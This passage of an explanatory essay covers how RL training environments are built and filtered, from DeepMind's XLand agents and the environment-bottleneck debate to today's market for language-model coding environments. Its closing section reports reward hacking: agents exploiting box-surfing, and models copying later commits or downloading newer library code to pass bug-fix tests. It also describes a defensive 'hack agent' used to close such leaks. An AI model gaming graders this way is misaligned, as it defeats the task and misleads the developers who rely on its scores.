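Stooke and colleagues give sample thresholds for each condition. The agent must score above 450 in fewer than 10% of episodes and beat the random player by more than 2 points in over 90%. The random player must average less than 5. With ten episodes, this means the agent must never score above 450 and must beat the random player by more than 2 points every time. The table applies these thresholds to three invented tasks.

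| | Hold a sphere in plain view | Carry a cube to the highest floor | Bring a sphere to a pyramid behind a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's scores | 400 to 800 | 0 in seven episodes, 40 to 90 in three | 30 to 210 |
| Random player's scores | 0 to 10, average 3 | All 0 | 0 in nine episodes, 10 in one, average 1 |
| Episodes in which the agent scores above 450 (must be 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes in which the agent wins by more than 2 (must be 10) | 10 | 3 | 10 |
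| Random player's average (must be below 5) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Result | Rejected as too easy | Rejected as too hard | Used for training |

Suppose the sphere in the last task tended to roll towards the pyramid by itself, so that the random player scored 20 every time. The agent would still win all ten comparisons, but the system would reject the task because a player can earn points without doing anything sensible.

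In the actual runs, training began with looser settings. A task counted as solved only if the agent scored above 375 in all ten episodes, and the agent needed to beat the random player in only one of them. Population-based training then adjusted the thresholds, as it had adjusted the reward tables of DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents. Agents that did better on separate validation tasks passed on their filter settings and current training tasks, so filters that selected useful tasks tended to spread.

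From the third generation of agents onwards, the filters selected stronger opponents and more competitive games, although no filter referred to competition. They also selected goals with fewer options, which are harder because the agent can't choose an easier way to score.

### Five generations

A new agent has trouble starting to learn because it rarely satisfies any goal by chance. Ordinary rewards can also discourage it from experimenting. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, so an agent that moves an object may unknowingly end a situation that was earning points.

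For the first two generations, the researchers used *self reward-play* instead. If the goal is to have a sphere near a cube, the agent earns a point by bringing them together. The goal flips each time the agent achieves it, so the agent earns the next point by separating them. This resembles a contest with one agent playing both sides in turn, and it rewards the agent for learning how to change its environment. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward.

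The agents in each new generation started with fresh networks. For the first 4 billion steps, they learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also joined the pool of co-players, which had begun with one player that stood still and one that acted at random. The pool was like a very small version of AlphaStar's league, without exploiters. To check that the new generations weren't just benefiting from extra training time, the researchers kept training the fourth generation, and the fifth still overtook it.

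Stooke and colleagues also removed parts of the method to measure how much each contributed. In training runs of 20 billion steps that began by imitating an agent from self reward-play, they compared scores near the bottom of the range, on the tasks the agents found difficult. Removing the evolution of settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%, and also replacing the specially designed network with a simpler one lowered it by roughly another 30%. Removing only the task filters lowered the score by about 65%, so the large supply of games was of limited use without a way to choose among them.

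None of these comparisons removed the rival players, so they don't show how much of the agents' ability came from competition. Rivals that keep improving are a different source of challenge from tasks selected for the right difficulty.

### What the scores mean

The main test used 1,678 combinations of a world and a game. The agent played each with seven different sets of co-players, making 11,746 tasks. Training excluded these worlds and games, as well as versions of the games with the objects' colours swapped.

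Raw scores on these tasks are hard to compare because the best achievable score differs from task to task. The researchers therefore divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable one, based on the strongest mixture of agents they had already trained. A score of 300 on a task where the best known players get 600 becomes 50%, and a score of 40 where they get 50 becomes 80%. They then sorted these *normalised scores* from worst to best and read off percentiles. A 10th-percentile score of 82% means the agent reached at least 82% of the estimated best score on nine tasks out of ten.

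The system compared agents only on their score percentiles up to the median. An agent that plays 40% of the games perfectly and scores zero in the rest has a score of zero at all of those percentiles, so it ranks below an agent that reaches 10% of the reference score in every game. This suits the project's aim of broad ability.

| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent scored at all | 91% | 95% |
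| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the reference players for the test were agents from earlier in the project, which the final agent often beat. A score of 112% does not mean the agent played perfectly or better than a person.

The best-known result is that the agent scored some reward on every test task a human could solve. To do this, it only had to satisfy the goal for one step out of 900, or about 0.13 seconds. An agent could do this by briefly stumbling into the right position, so the result rules out total failure but doesn't show that the agent solved the tasks.

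The phrase "a human could solve" excludes the roughly 5% of tasks on which the agent scored nothing. The researchers examined these failures and found that nearly all required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which can be impossible if that player doesn't cooperate. In one other task, a physics bug had put an object out of reach. These exclusions are reasonable, but the researchers chose them after seeing which tasks the agent had failed.

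### The hand-written tasks

The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. Some were familiar games, and others tested a particular ability, such as remembering where an object is after losing sight of it. The final agent averaged 585 points out of 900 across all 42.

In XLand's version of capture the flag, which uses cubes as flags, the final agent usually found its way home with the other player's cube, while the best agent of the previous generation often got lost. As the hider in hide and seek, the final agent moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. As the seeker, it followed its opponent closely, whereas its predecessor stood still once the hider was in view.

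The researchers also played 13 versions of the fifth-generation agent, saved at different stages of training, against each other. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although they had never trained on hide-and-seek or against one another. In a variant of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, later versions cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate versions that had trained much less.

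The agent never scored on six of the 42 tasks:

| Task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that it could see but not approach directly |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a player that follows it onto a floor of a certain colour |
| Make Follow Hard | Do the same with a smaller and higher floor |
| Sheep Herder | Get the other player to stand near certain objects |
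| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Get to an object on the other side of a wide gap |

Humans could presumably solve the hand-written tasks that the agents failed, so the claim about humanly solvable tasks holds for the automatically generated test set but not for the hand-written one. In the gap task, agents fell into a chasm and couldn't get out. Players could escape from anywhere in the training worlds, so the agents had never needed to be careful. In the tasks that involved following another player, the agents couldn't see that player's goal. They needed to test how the player reacted to their movements, but they didn't.

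The evidence on tool use is mixed. Stooke and colleagues describe an agent that throws objects around until a slab lands against a ledge, then freezes the slab there and climbs up. Yet they list Tool Use Climb 1, which fits the same description, as a failure. DeepMind wrote of "glimpses of tool use" and said the behaviours it saw often appeared accidental.

Further training helped a great deal. The researchers trained the agent on each of a selection of the hand-written tasks for 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes on their hardware and equalled 0.05% of the agent's original training.

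| Agent | Average share of the 900 possible points |
|---|---|
| New network, trained on the task for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, no further training | 39% |
| XLand agent, trained on the task for 100 million steps | 77% |

Networks trained from scratch scored zero on most of these tasks. The XLand agent even learned to lead the other player in Make Follow Easy, which it had failed completely before. It benefited much more from its earlier training than OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did from theirs, and this benefit is the best evidence that XLand taught reusable skills. But OpenAI's agents had to use familiar objects for new kinds of purposes, while the XLand agent's new tasks had kinds of goals it already knew.

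### One physics, one set of controls

XLand was less varied than its number of games suggests. Every game had the same physics and the same controls for moving, looking, grabbing and using a gadget. The goals referred to nine objects, two players ("me" and "opponent") and five floors. They could describe only a single moment, so no goal could require a player to visit two places in a particular order. These few elements can be combined into a huge number of games, but an agent that can play all of them may still know little about anything outside XLand.

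A game held out from training could still be a new combination of familiar parts. Agents had never played hide-and-seek, for example, but they had played games in which their own goal was to see the other player while that player pursued something else. Agents could also only receive goals that their 212 predicates could express, so nobody could ask them to play Go or even the original Quake version of capture the flag.

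Within those limits, the agents were much more flexible than earlier ones. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar could pursue only the goal of the game they had trained on. When Stooke and colleagues changed an XLand agent's goal in the middle of an episode, which had never happened in training, it scored almost as well as if it had had the new goal from the start. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this level of generality "entirely unprecedented" for an RL agent, as far as its author knew. DeepMind more cautiously described the agents as "starting to be generally capable within this task space".

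### AdA, the successor

The XLand agents experimented when they didn't know what to do, but they had not trained to get better at a task over several attempts. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA to do this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their version of XLand has hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA gets several tries at each task and keeps its memory between them, so it can use the rules it discovers on the next try without any change to its network. On 30 new hand-written tasks, AdA and human players improved at similar rates. But AdA could not solve a task that required using one object to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in its training.

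AdA also used a much larger network than the 2021 agent. Its largest version had over 500 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while Marius Hobbhahn's estimate for the 2021 agent, quoted in a LessWrong discussion, was 3.5 million. Bauer and colleagues found that larger networks, longer memories and a larger pool of tasks all improved AdA's ability to adapt.

Competition, however, had almost disappeared from AdA's training. The version of AdA that matched humans trained alone, and a second version trained on a mixture of solo games and games in which both players had the same goal. Neither needed an opponent to learn to adapt quickly. Both projects used a very large space of tasks and automatically selected those at the edge of the agent's ability.

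In 2021, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the XLand agent the "GPT-1" of goal-directed general AI and expected an equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's much more capable language model, two papers later. AdA was an advance, but it still acted only in XLand. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote that open-ended, self-improving AI "remains elusive". The group, which included four people who had worked on AdA, proposed building such systems on top of foundation models, which learn from internet-scale data. DeepMind's later game-playing agent, SIMA 2, uses the company's Gemini model to act in several 3D worlds. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the games researcher Julian Togelius called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train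 systems to play multiple games had not succeeded.

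## Why was environment design expected to be the bottleneck?

XLand could generate its own games, but only because a team had built its physics, its objects and its language of goals, and the agents' skills extended little beyond what those parts allowed. This limit was an example of the "problem problem", the shortage of environments that Leibo and colleagues had described in 2019.

### Worlds as laborious as video games

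By 2019, RL agents could navigate virtual mazes, forage over rough terrain and pass tests of memory and visual search borrowed from psychology. Leibo and colleagues found these results impressive but thought that further progress of this kind would need ever richer worlds. They compared building these worlds to designing video games. More computers would not remove this limit, because they would speed up training but not the design of new worlds.

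Evolution had no one to design its environments. The proposed explanation is that living things serve as environments for one another. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which made possible the later life that depends on it. Human societies also keep changing their own rules, so their members have to keep learning. On this view, autocurricula would reduce AI research's reliance on human designers in the same way, because the agents would supply the problems.

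In the projects that followed, competition made games harder but not much broader. OpenAI's designers still had to add random variation to Dota, and the agents playing hide-and-seek developed only six stages of strategy. Researchers also had to choose the game, and it was not obvious which games, if any, would make agents more generally intelligent.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, took up this question. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pictures training as a walk across a landscape. Each point is one possible setting of a network's parameters, and its height is how badly that network performs in the training environment. The training algorithm moves downhill, but it can measure only the slope where it stands. An environment is good for producing general AI if two things are true:

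- Generally intelligent networks perform much better in it than other networks, so they lie much lower in the landscape.
- The slopes usually lead towards them, without too many hollows where training can get stuck.

The *easy paths hypothesis* is that many environments meet both conditions. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that few do, even among complicated environments with many tasks, so training usually gets stuck when the network has only narrow skills.

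Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, noted that general intelligence could usually be hard for training to reach, even if it were the best solution in most environments. Training would still miss it if other changes to the network reduced error faster. For example, if a network is learning a hundred kinds of puzzle, a trick that works on one kind lowers its error immediately, but the first parts of a general method of reasoning don't lower it until the rest are in place, so training will pick up the tricks. Similarly, aircraft in StarCraft II were worth building, but an agent's first attempts with them lost games.

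Silver and colleagues came down on the side of easy paths a year later, with their conjecture that reward is enough.

### Why chess and Go counted against easy paths

Ngo assumes that future learning algorithms will have little built-in knowledge of how to think. He bases this on RL researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. If Ngo's assumption is right, what a network learns depends mostly on its training environment.

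On that assumption, the history of AI is discouraging. Beating the best humans at chess, Go or StarCraft turned out not to require general intelligence, although people once thought chess would. The programs that did so had skills that were useless outside their game. Ngo attributes this to how good neural networks are at learning exactly what the feedback rewards. Large ones can even memorise random answers.

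Feedback always concerns a particular task, so researchers can't directly reward a network for handling tasks it wasn't trained on. They can add more tasks, but they can't cover everything they would want a general AI to do. They can also use *regularisation*, a family of techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data. Ngo expected this to help, but nobody knew whether it could make networks generalise as broadly as humans, who can do mathematics even though they didn't evolve to do it.

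His conclusion is broader than the record supports. Chess, Go and StarCraft are single games, so they show that mastering one hard game isn't enough, but they are much weaker evidence about very large mixtures of tasks. XLand, a later attempt at such a mixture, had better but still limited results.

### Why human evolution is weak evidence

One objection, similar to an argument Clune had made, is that humans became generally intelligent without anybody designing their environment for it. Ngo replies that this evidence suffers from a selection effect, because only a generally intelligent species can ask how it became intelligent.

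Imagine a million planets with animal life. If easy paths are common, perhaps half of the planets produce a species that can do science. If easy paths are rare, perhaps only one does. In both cases, every species that wonders about the matter will find that its own environment was good enough. Human existence therefore proves that a suitable environment is possible, but doesn't show how lucky our ancestors were to have it. (Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. On one view, people should think it more likely that they live in a universe with many observers, which would favour easy paths.)

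The human example might count for less if our ancestors' environment was special, and Ngo thinks it had many features that could have mattered. Our ancestors lived in large groups, hunted together, ate cooked meat, had long childhoods and gained from teaching and from catching people who broke the rules. They also had dexterous fingers and good control of their voices. If general intelligence needed most of these at once, designers would have trouble reproducing them, particularly as biologists don't know the full list.

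Ngo also imagines giving another species as many neurons as a human, without making its brain heavier or increasing the energy it uses. The species' body stays the same while its brain evolves for about a hundred million years, with no humans around. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should become generally intelligent under these conditions. Ngo expects that most would not become intelligent enough for advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Some are too solitary to benefit from communication, and some can't handle complex tools. Others might soon get so good at exploiting other animals that they would gain nothing from being more intelligent.

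One reader summarised this as "elephants didn't evolve intelligence". Ngo replied that the important part was the prediction that elephants *wouldn't* evolve it. The fact that they didn't is hardly informative, he argued, because if they had, elephants would now be wondering why primates hadn't.

Nobody can run the thought experiment, so its result is only Ngo's expectation. He also notes that other animals share much of our history. If sexual selection turned out to be essential, for example, most of the animals in the experiment would already have it, while an AI's training environment would not. In that case, even if many species became intelligent, that would be weak evidence about simulated worlds.

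Designers have some advantages over evolution, such as being able to give an AI gigabytes of language, which humans had to invent. But Ngo expected other ingredients to be much harder to supply. The most advanced video games didn't come close to letting players manipulate objects as flexibly as people can with their hands. An AI meant to invent scientific theories might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn from. He was still "very uncertain" at the end, but thought hard paths were plausible enough that people should expect general AI to take longer than they otherwise would.

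### Was anybody short of environments?

One commenter objected that RL researchers in 2020 already had more environments than they could solve. A lack of environments had not held back work on Go or on building one agent for a standard set of 57 Atari games. OpenAI's Universe, a platform meant to turn ordinary computer programs into RL environments, had failed even though plenty of tasks were available. Even GPT-3 had not used up its training text. The commenter doubted that many researchers would name running out of unsolved environments as their biggest problem.

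Ngo answered that this was not very useful evidence, because existing environments could be plentiful and still be the wrong ones. He cared more about whether better environments would bring general AI much closer. But he accepted that the case for environments already being a bottleneck was much weaker, and said the post was mainly about the coming decades. As a test, he proposed imagining that researchers received 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they wouldn't know what to train on to get much closer to general AI, environments would become the bottleneck unless somebody worked on them first.

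The commenter also described how the Atari test set was chosen, which supports Ngo's argument more than it weakens it. The makers of the test set started with 381 games listed on Wikipedia, found 123 that were suitable and picked 50 of those at random. The commenter wondered how research would have gone if two very hard games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, had been left out. If a random draw could change the direction of the field, the choice of environments mattered even when there was no shortage of them.

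### The argument over GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI had published only weeks before, was the harder case for Ngo's argument. A commenter he calls Steve argued that evolution had faced a chicken-and-egg problem with language, because speaking is useless without listeners who understand, and there is nothing to understand until somebody speaks. An AI that trains on text avoids this problem. GPT-3 had learned many human-like concepts from text, and Steve thought its remaining failings came from "the wrong architecture, not the wrong environment".

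Ngo liked the point about language and edited the post to reflect it. But he doubted that GPT-3 could reason, and thought that training on text alone might well level off before any successor could. The two of them then worked out where they differed:

| | Steve | Ngo |
|---|---|---|
| Why GPT-3 can't reason | Its design, the transformer, isn't suited to reasoning | Predicting text doesn't call for reasoning |
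| What would happen if a better design trained on the same text | It could become a general AI | It would probably still fail to reason |

Ngo compared GPT-3's fluency to the chess skill of IBM's Deep Blue. He saw both as cases of a system doing a task well without general intelligence, though he called GPT-3 significantly weaker evidence. Shah mostly agreed but would not rule out that a larger transformer would learn to reason.

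Shah had also seen hard paths as a central reason to expect general AI later than many colleagues did. But GPT-3 was so general that he had started to put more weight on the idea that designing the environment "won't be too hard". Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence against his own position, and that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

Some readers worried about discussing this topic publicly. One asked anyone who understood which environments produce general intelligence not to publish that knowledge, arguing that it would speed up AI more than it would help make AI safe. Ngo would not have shared a simple trick for generating random environments, but he thought it was fine to discuss the possible importance of multi-agent worlds.

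### What text supplied

In the post, Ngo mentioned in passing a possible world in which training on the entire internet provides an easy path, and the real world has turned out to be fairly close to that.

*The Second Half*, an essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, recounts how OpenAI first tried to reach general AI by building environments. It built Gym, a standard collection of RL games, and then World of Bits and Universe, which were meant to turn the web and the computer into games as well. The idea was that an algorithm that could master every digital world would amount to a digital AGI. The company made progress on Dota and a robot hand, but it never came close to an agent that could use a computer or navigate the web, and agents trained in one domain could not use their skills in another. Yao argues that the agents lacked prior knowledge, which later came from training on language.

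This counts against the claim that a shortage of environments held RL back. A web page is a good environment for an agent that already knows what a button, a password and an airline are, but an agent that starts from random weights would have to discover all of that by clicking. A thousand more websites to practise on would not have helped it much. The language models that later played hide-and-seek also began with knowledge that OpenAI's original agents lacked.

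Text also covered far more subjects than any simulator. XLand's goals could refer only to a handful of objects, players and floors. People have written about cooking, contract law, chemistry and how to comfort a friend, and a network that learns to predict all this writing has to learn something about each subject. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested that such material is so valuable partly because text, art and sound preserve traces of the paths people have explored, which can help others who are stuck. This is close to what Leibo and colleagues called cultural memory. The long sequence of challenges took place among people, and language models learned from the written record of it.

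Text is a much denser source of feedback too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* stresses that a model predicting text gets one token's worth of information from each prediction, where a token is a word or part of one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The result of a whole game of StarCraft II (a win, a draw or a loss) carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Most tokens are partly predictable, so they carry far less than the maximum, and designers can add rewards during a game, as OpenAI did in Dota. Even so, the gap is very large over a whole training run, and it is widest at the start, when an agent loses nearly every game and learns almost nothing from each loss.

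In the 2025 essay *The Only Important Technology Is the Internet*, AI researcher Kevin Lu argues that the field gives too much credit to inventions such as the transformer and too little to data. The internet is huge and varied, holds material at every level of difficulty, and grew because people wanted to use it. Lu asks what could do for RL what the internet did for text prediction.

Lu's argument slightly overstates the case. The web was already vast years before anyone trained a model like GPT-3 on it, because researchers first needed a network design and enough computing power to absorb that much text. But Lu's view does reconcile Ngo with his critics. Ngo was right that the source of training mattered more than the cleverness of the algorithm, and his critics were right that nobody had to design that source, because hundreds of millions of people had already written the text for other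 reasons.

### The version that survived

Steve and Ngo were both partly wrong about reasoning. Transformers did learn to reason, so their design was not the obstacle, and predicting text took them further than Ngo had expected. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, from 2020 to 2023 developers mainly scaled up training on internet text, and in 2024 they began to scale up RL that trains models to produce chains of thought, or written step-by-step reasoning. *the paradigm* (2025) describes this order, broad learning from data and then RL towards a specific goal, as the way to train AI systems reliably at arbitrary tasks. AlphaStar had already followed the same order in 2019, using human replays instead of internet text.

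The strong version of the bottleneck claim, that general AI would have to wait until somebody built a rich enough world, was therefore wrong. But the weaker claim that some skills require a training environment has held up well. To learn to act, see what happens and correct course over a long task, a model needs somewhere to practise and a way of scoring the results. Text can't respond to what a model does, and it mostly records finished work, such as a working program or a published proof, with much less of the failed attempts before it. Ngo's test of 10,000 times more computing power looks prescient for these skills, and AI companies now pay for training environments that they once had little use for.

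People still disagree about how much AI progress would speed up with better environments. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* mostly dismisses the argument that they will push progress above its existing trend. Progress could still depend on better environments, because if developers have been improving them all along, the trend already includes the benefit, and developers would have to keep building better ones just to stay on it.

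## Why are training environments scarce again for language-model agents?

The new demand for environments began in late 2024 with o1, a language model that OpenAI trained by RL on mathematics and coding problems. A program can check solutions to these problems by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests on the code. Developers had already used RL to make language models give replies that people preferred, but that training involved few tools and hardly any environment to act in.

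Developers have since extended RL on checkable tasks to web browsing, spreadsheets and other office work. Each new skill needs a supply of tasks, a working environment and a *grader*, the test, program or model that scores each attempt. Most of these environments have to be built, whereas the text of the internet already existed. *AutoGym* (2026), which presents a way to generate environments automatically, argues that their shortage increasingly holds back language-model agents more than the learning algorithm does. Ngo expected much the same in 2020.

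### The parts of a coding task

In January 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews for the research group Epoch AI with 18 people from environment startups, leading AI companies and newer laboratories. One common task they described is fixing a bug in existing software. The table shows the parts of one such task, which involves Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The bug is that when charts share an axis, clearing one of them brings back markings that the user had hidden.

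| Part | What it contains | In the Matplotlib task |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | A project's code and the history of its saved changes, called *commits* | Matplotlib as it stood before its developers fixed the bug |
| Prompt | The instruction to the model | A description of the bug |
| Tools | The actions the model can take | Reading and editing files, running programs |
| Tests | The grader | Some tests that fail until the bug is fixed, and others that passed before and must still pass |

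The model reads some files, changes a few lines, runs the program, looks at the error messages and tries again. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report from the company Prime Intellect, describes this loop as the model's responses alternating with the environment's until a stopping condition is met. The grader then runs the tests, and RL makes the steps of successful attempts more likely.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, shows how much checking such a task requires. Many of Xiaomi's tasks start from a fix contributed to a public project. If there is no good description of the bug, a language model writes one from the fix and is told not to give away the solution. Xiaomi runs the tests eight times to make sure they give the same results. A coding agent then attempts the task four times, and a second agent judges each solution independently.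 The tests may be too lax if the second agent considers a passing solution wrong, or they may require something that isn't in the prompt if it considers a failing solution right.

Bug fixes are among the cheaper tasks to make because the repository already exists. To train a model to use commercial software, builders usually write a working copy of it, such as a replica of Airbnb with invented listings or a clone of Excel. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. But a researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that many builders have an AI hastily write "a buggy website which isn't useful". The shortage is of good environments, which was also Ngo's concern.

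### What environments cost

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed on the price of a task, but only one gave the Slack figure. The figure for ordinary websites is from SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, which also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these website replicas to train ChatGPT Agent.

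In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, the largest sum reported. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went to the environments themselves. The sum is still small compared with spending on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI, a larger company at the time, would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026.

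Companies don't spend more to relieve the environment bottleneck partly because money doesn't quickly buy quality. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. For instance, companies have to make sure the experts aren't using a language model to write the tasks.

A bad task also wastes computation. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. One use of the task then costs 64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480, and five uses over its lifetime cost $2,400, more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading customers to pay more for them, and its assumptions are on the high side. Xiaomi's models made 16 attempts per task at roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, or about 2 million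 tokens per use instead of 32 million. At Mechanize's price, that would cost around $30.

At that scale, environments can even cost more than computation. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on computation for the RL training of its larger model, and at the reported price that money would have bought fewer than nine replicas of Slack.

Companies also want tasks in bulk. In Mechanize's podcast episode *How bad data teaches models to write*, a speaker says that RL needs far more examples than a human researcher would, so buyers accept cheaper tasks for training and pay more per task for tests that researchers will study closely. A training run typically uses each task only a couple of times. Environments are therefore partly consumable, and a company that has bought many will soon need more.

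### The market in 2026

*Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) profiles Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that four of the top five American closed-model companies are paying customers and that annualised revenue is in the mid-eight figures. The data company Scale AI wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

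Much of the new money is going into simulated workplaces. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes simulated companies with code, support tickets, email and chat threads. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations, and that another company, micro1, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for building practice environments.

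Other large figures cover more than environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. Mercor agreed in July to buy Deeptune, which builds environments, but most of Mercor's business has been human feedback and evaluation. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, again with no separate figure for environments. The market is clearly growing, but adding these sums would not give its size.

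Buyers have also become more selective. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. Some developers build their own environments instead. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Doing so saves the supplier's margin and keeps the developer's training priorities secret, and for a subject like AI research, the developer's own staff are the experts. Xiaomi made coding tasks from its employees' everyday programming requests, though it also licensed tasks from outside suppliers.

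Until recently, an environment built for one training system often needed new connecting code to work with another. OpenEnv is meant to fix this with a shared interface. A training program uses the same three calls for a word game as for a calendar: reset() to start an episode, step() to submit an action and receive an observation and a reward, and state() to check the current situation.

Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face introduced a hub for such environments in *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (Hugging Face, 2025). A committee that includes Nvidia, Mercor and Prime Intellect began coordinating the project in June 2026, according to *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (Hugging Face, 2026). In October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which also hosts other shared standards for AI agents, took on the project. A common interface makes environments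 easier to exchange, but most of the difficulty is in deciding what an environment does and how to score it, which each builder still has to do.

### Why a task must be neither too easy nor too hard

Developers often train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a similar algorithm. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with each other. An attempt with score rᵢ receives the *advantage*

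Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average score and s is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the steps in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and passes once. The average score is 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The passing attempt's advantage is 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failure's is −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

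| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (In practice, programmers add a tiny number to s to avoid dividing by zero.) The eight attempts use as much computation as any others, but the model learns nothing from them. Xiaomi's system discards such groups. Even matches were the most useful in self-play for the same reason. If a model passes a task with probability p, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p), the expression that appeared in the Elo model, which is largest when p = 1/2.

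A hard task can still be useful if the model attempts it often enough. If the model passes 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

A model that passes a task 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from several interviewees, who wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never passes might be impossible. To rule that out, a builder can ask a person who hasn't seen the solution to solve it.

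One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with different pass rates, such as 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it starts to pass some that it had always failed. Once it passes a task about 70% of the time, the developer can replace that task with a harder one. XLand's filters did something similar, but its program could generate as many replacements as it needed. Spreadsheet tasks also don't get harder on their own, as opponents in self-play do.

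Suppliers therefore have to keep making harder tasks. Wu estimates that Halluminate's environments have to become about twice as complex every six to eight months to remain useful for the best models. They might require longer sequences of actions or contain more files. Wu's firm profits from the need for harder tasks, but the way GRPO works suggests that the need is real. As models improve, groups of attempts with mixed results become groups in which every attempt passes, and those groups produce no training signal.

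### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or grader instead of doing what was intended. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did this when they surfed on boxes. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was an environment's most important quality, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

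Models can cheat on some coding tasks by reading future commits. The task gives the model an old version of a program with a bug in it, but if the task's builder copied the project's entire history, that history includes the developers' later fix. A model that finds the fix can copy it and pass every test. RL then reinforces searching for the answer, and the model gets no practice at finding bugs.

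Deleting the later commits removes only one way for a model to look up the fix. In the Matplotlib task, Xiaomi's model downloaded the latest version of the library and read the corrected file. In a task about pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, it installed a newer release and inspected the code. These are hacks because the tasks were supposed to teach the model to repair the program itself, though a programmer at work might sensibly do either to get rid of a bug.

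Xiaomi now removes later commits, build logs and leftover files that might contain the solution, and cuts off network access. It then runs a "hack agent" on each environment to look for remaining leaks. The agent found many that nobody had noticed during training, and more after each round of repairs. Xiaomi repeated the search and repairs until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. The hack agent does much the same job as AlphaStar's exploiters, except that Xiaomi uses its findings to repair the environment instead of training the main agent directly.

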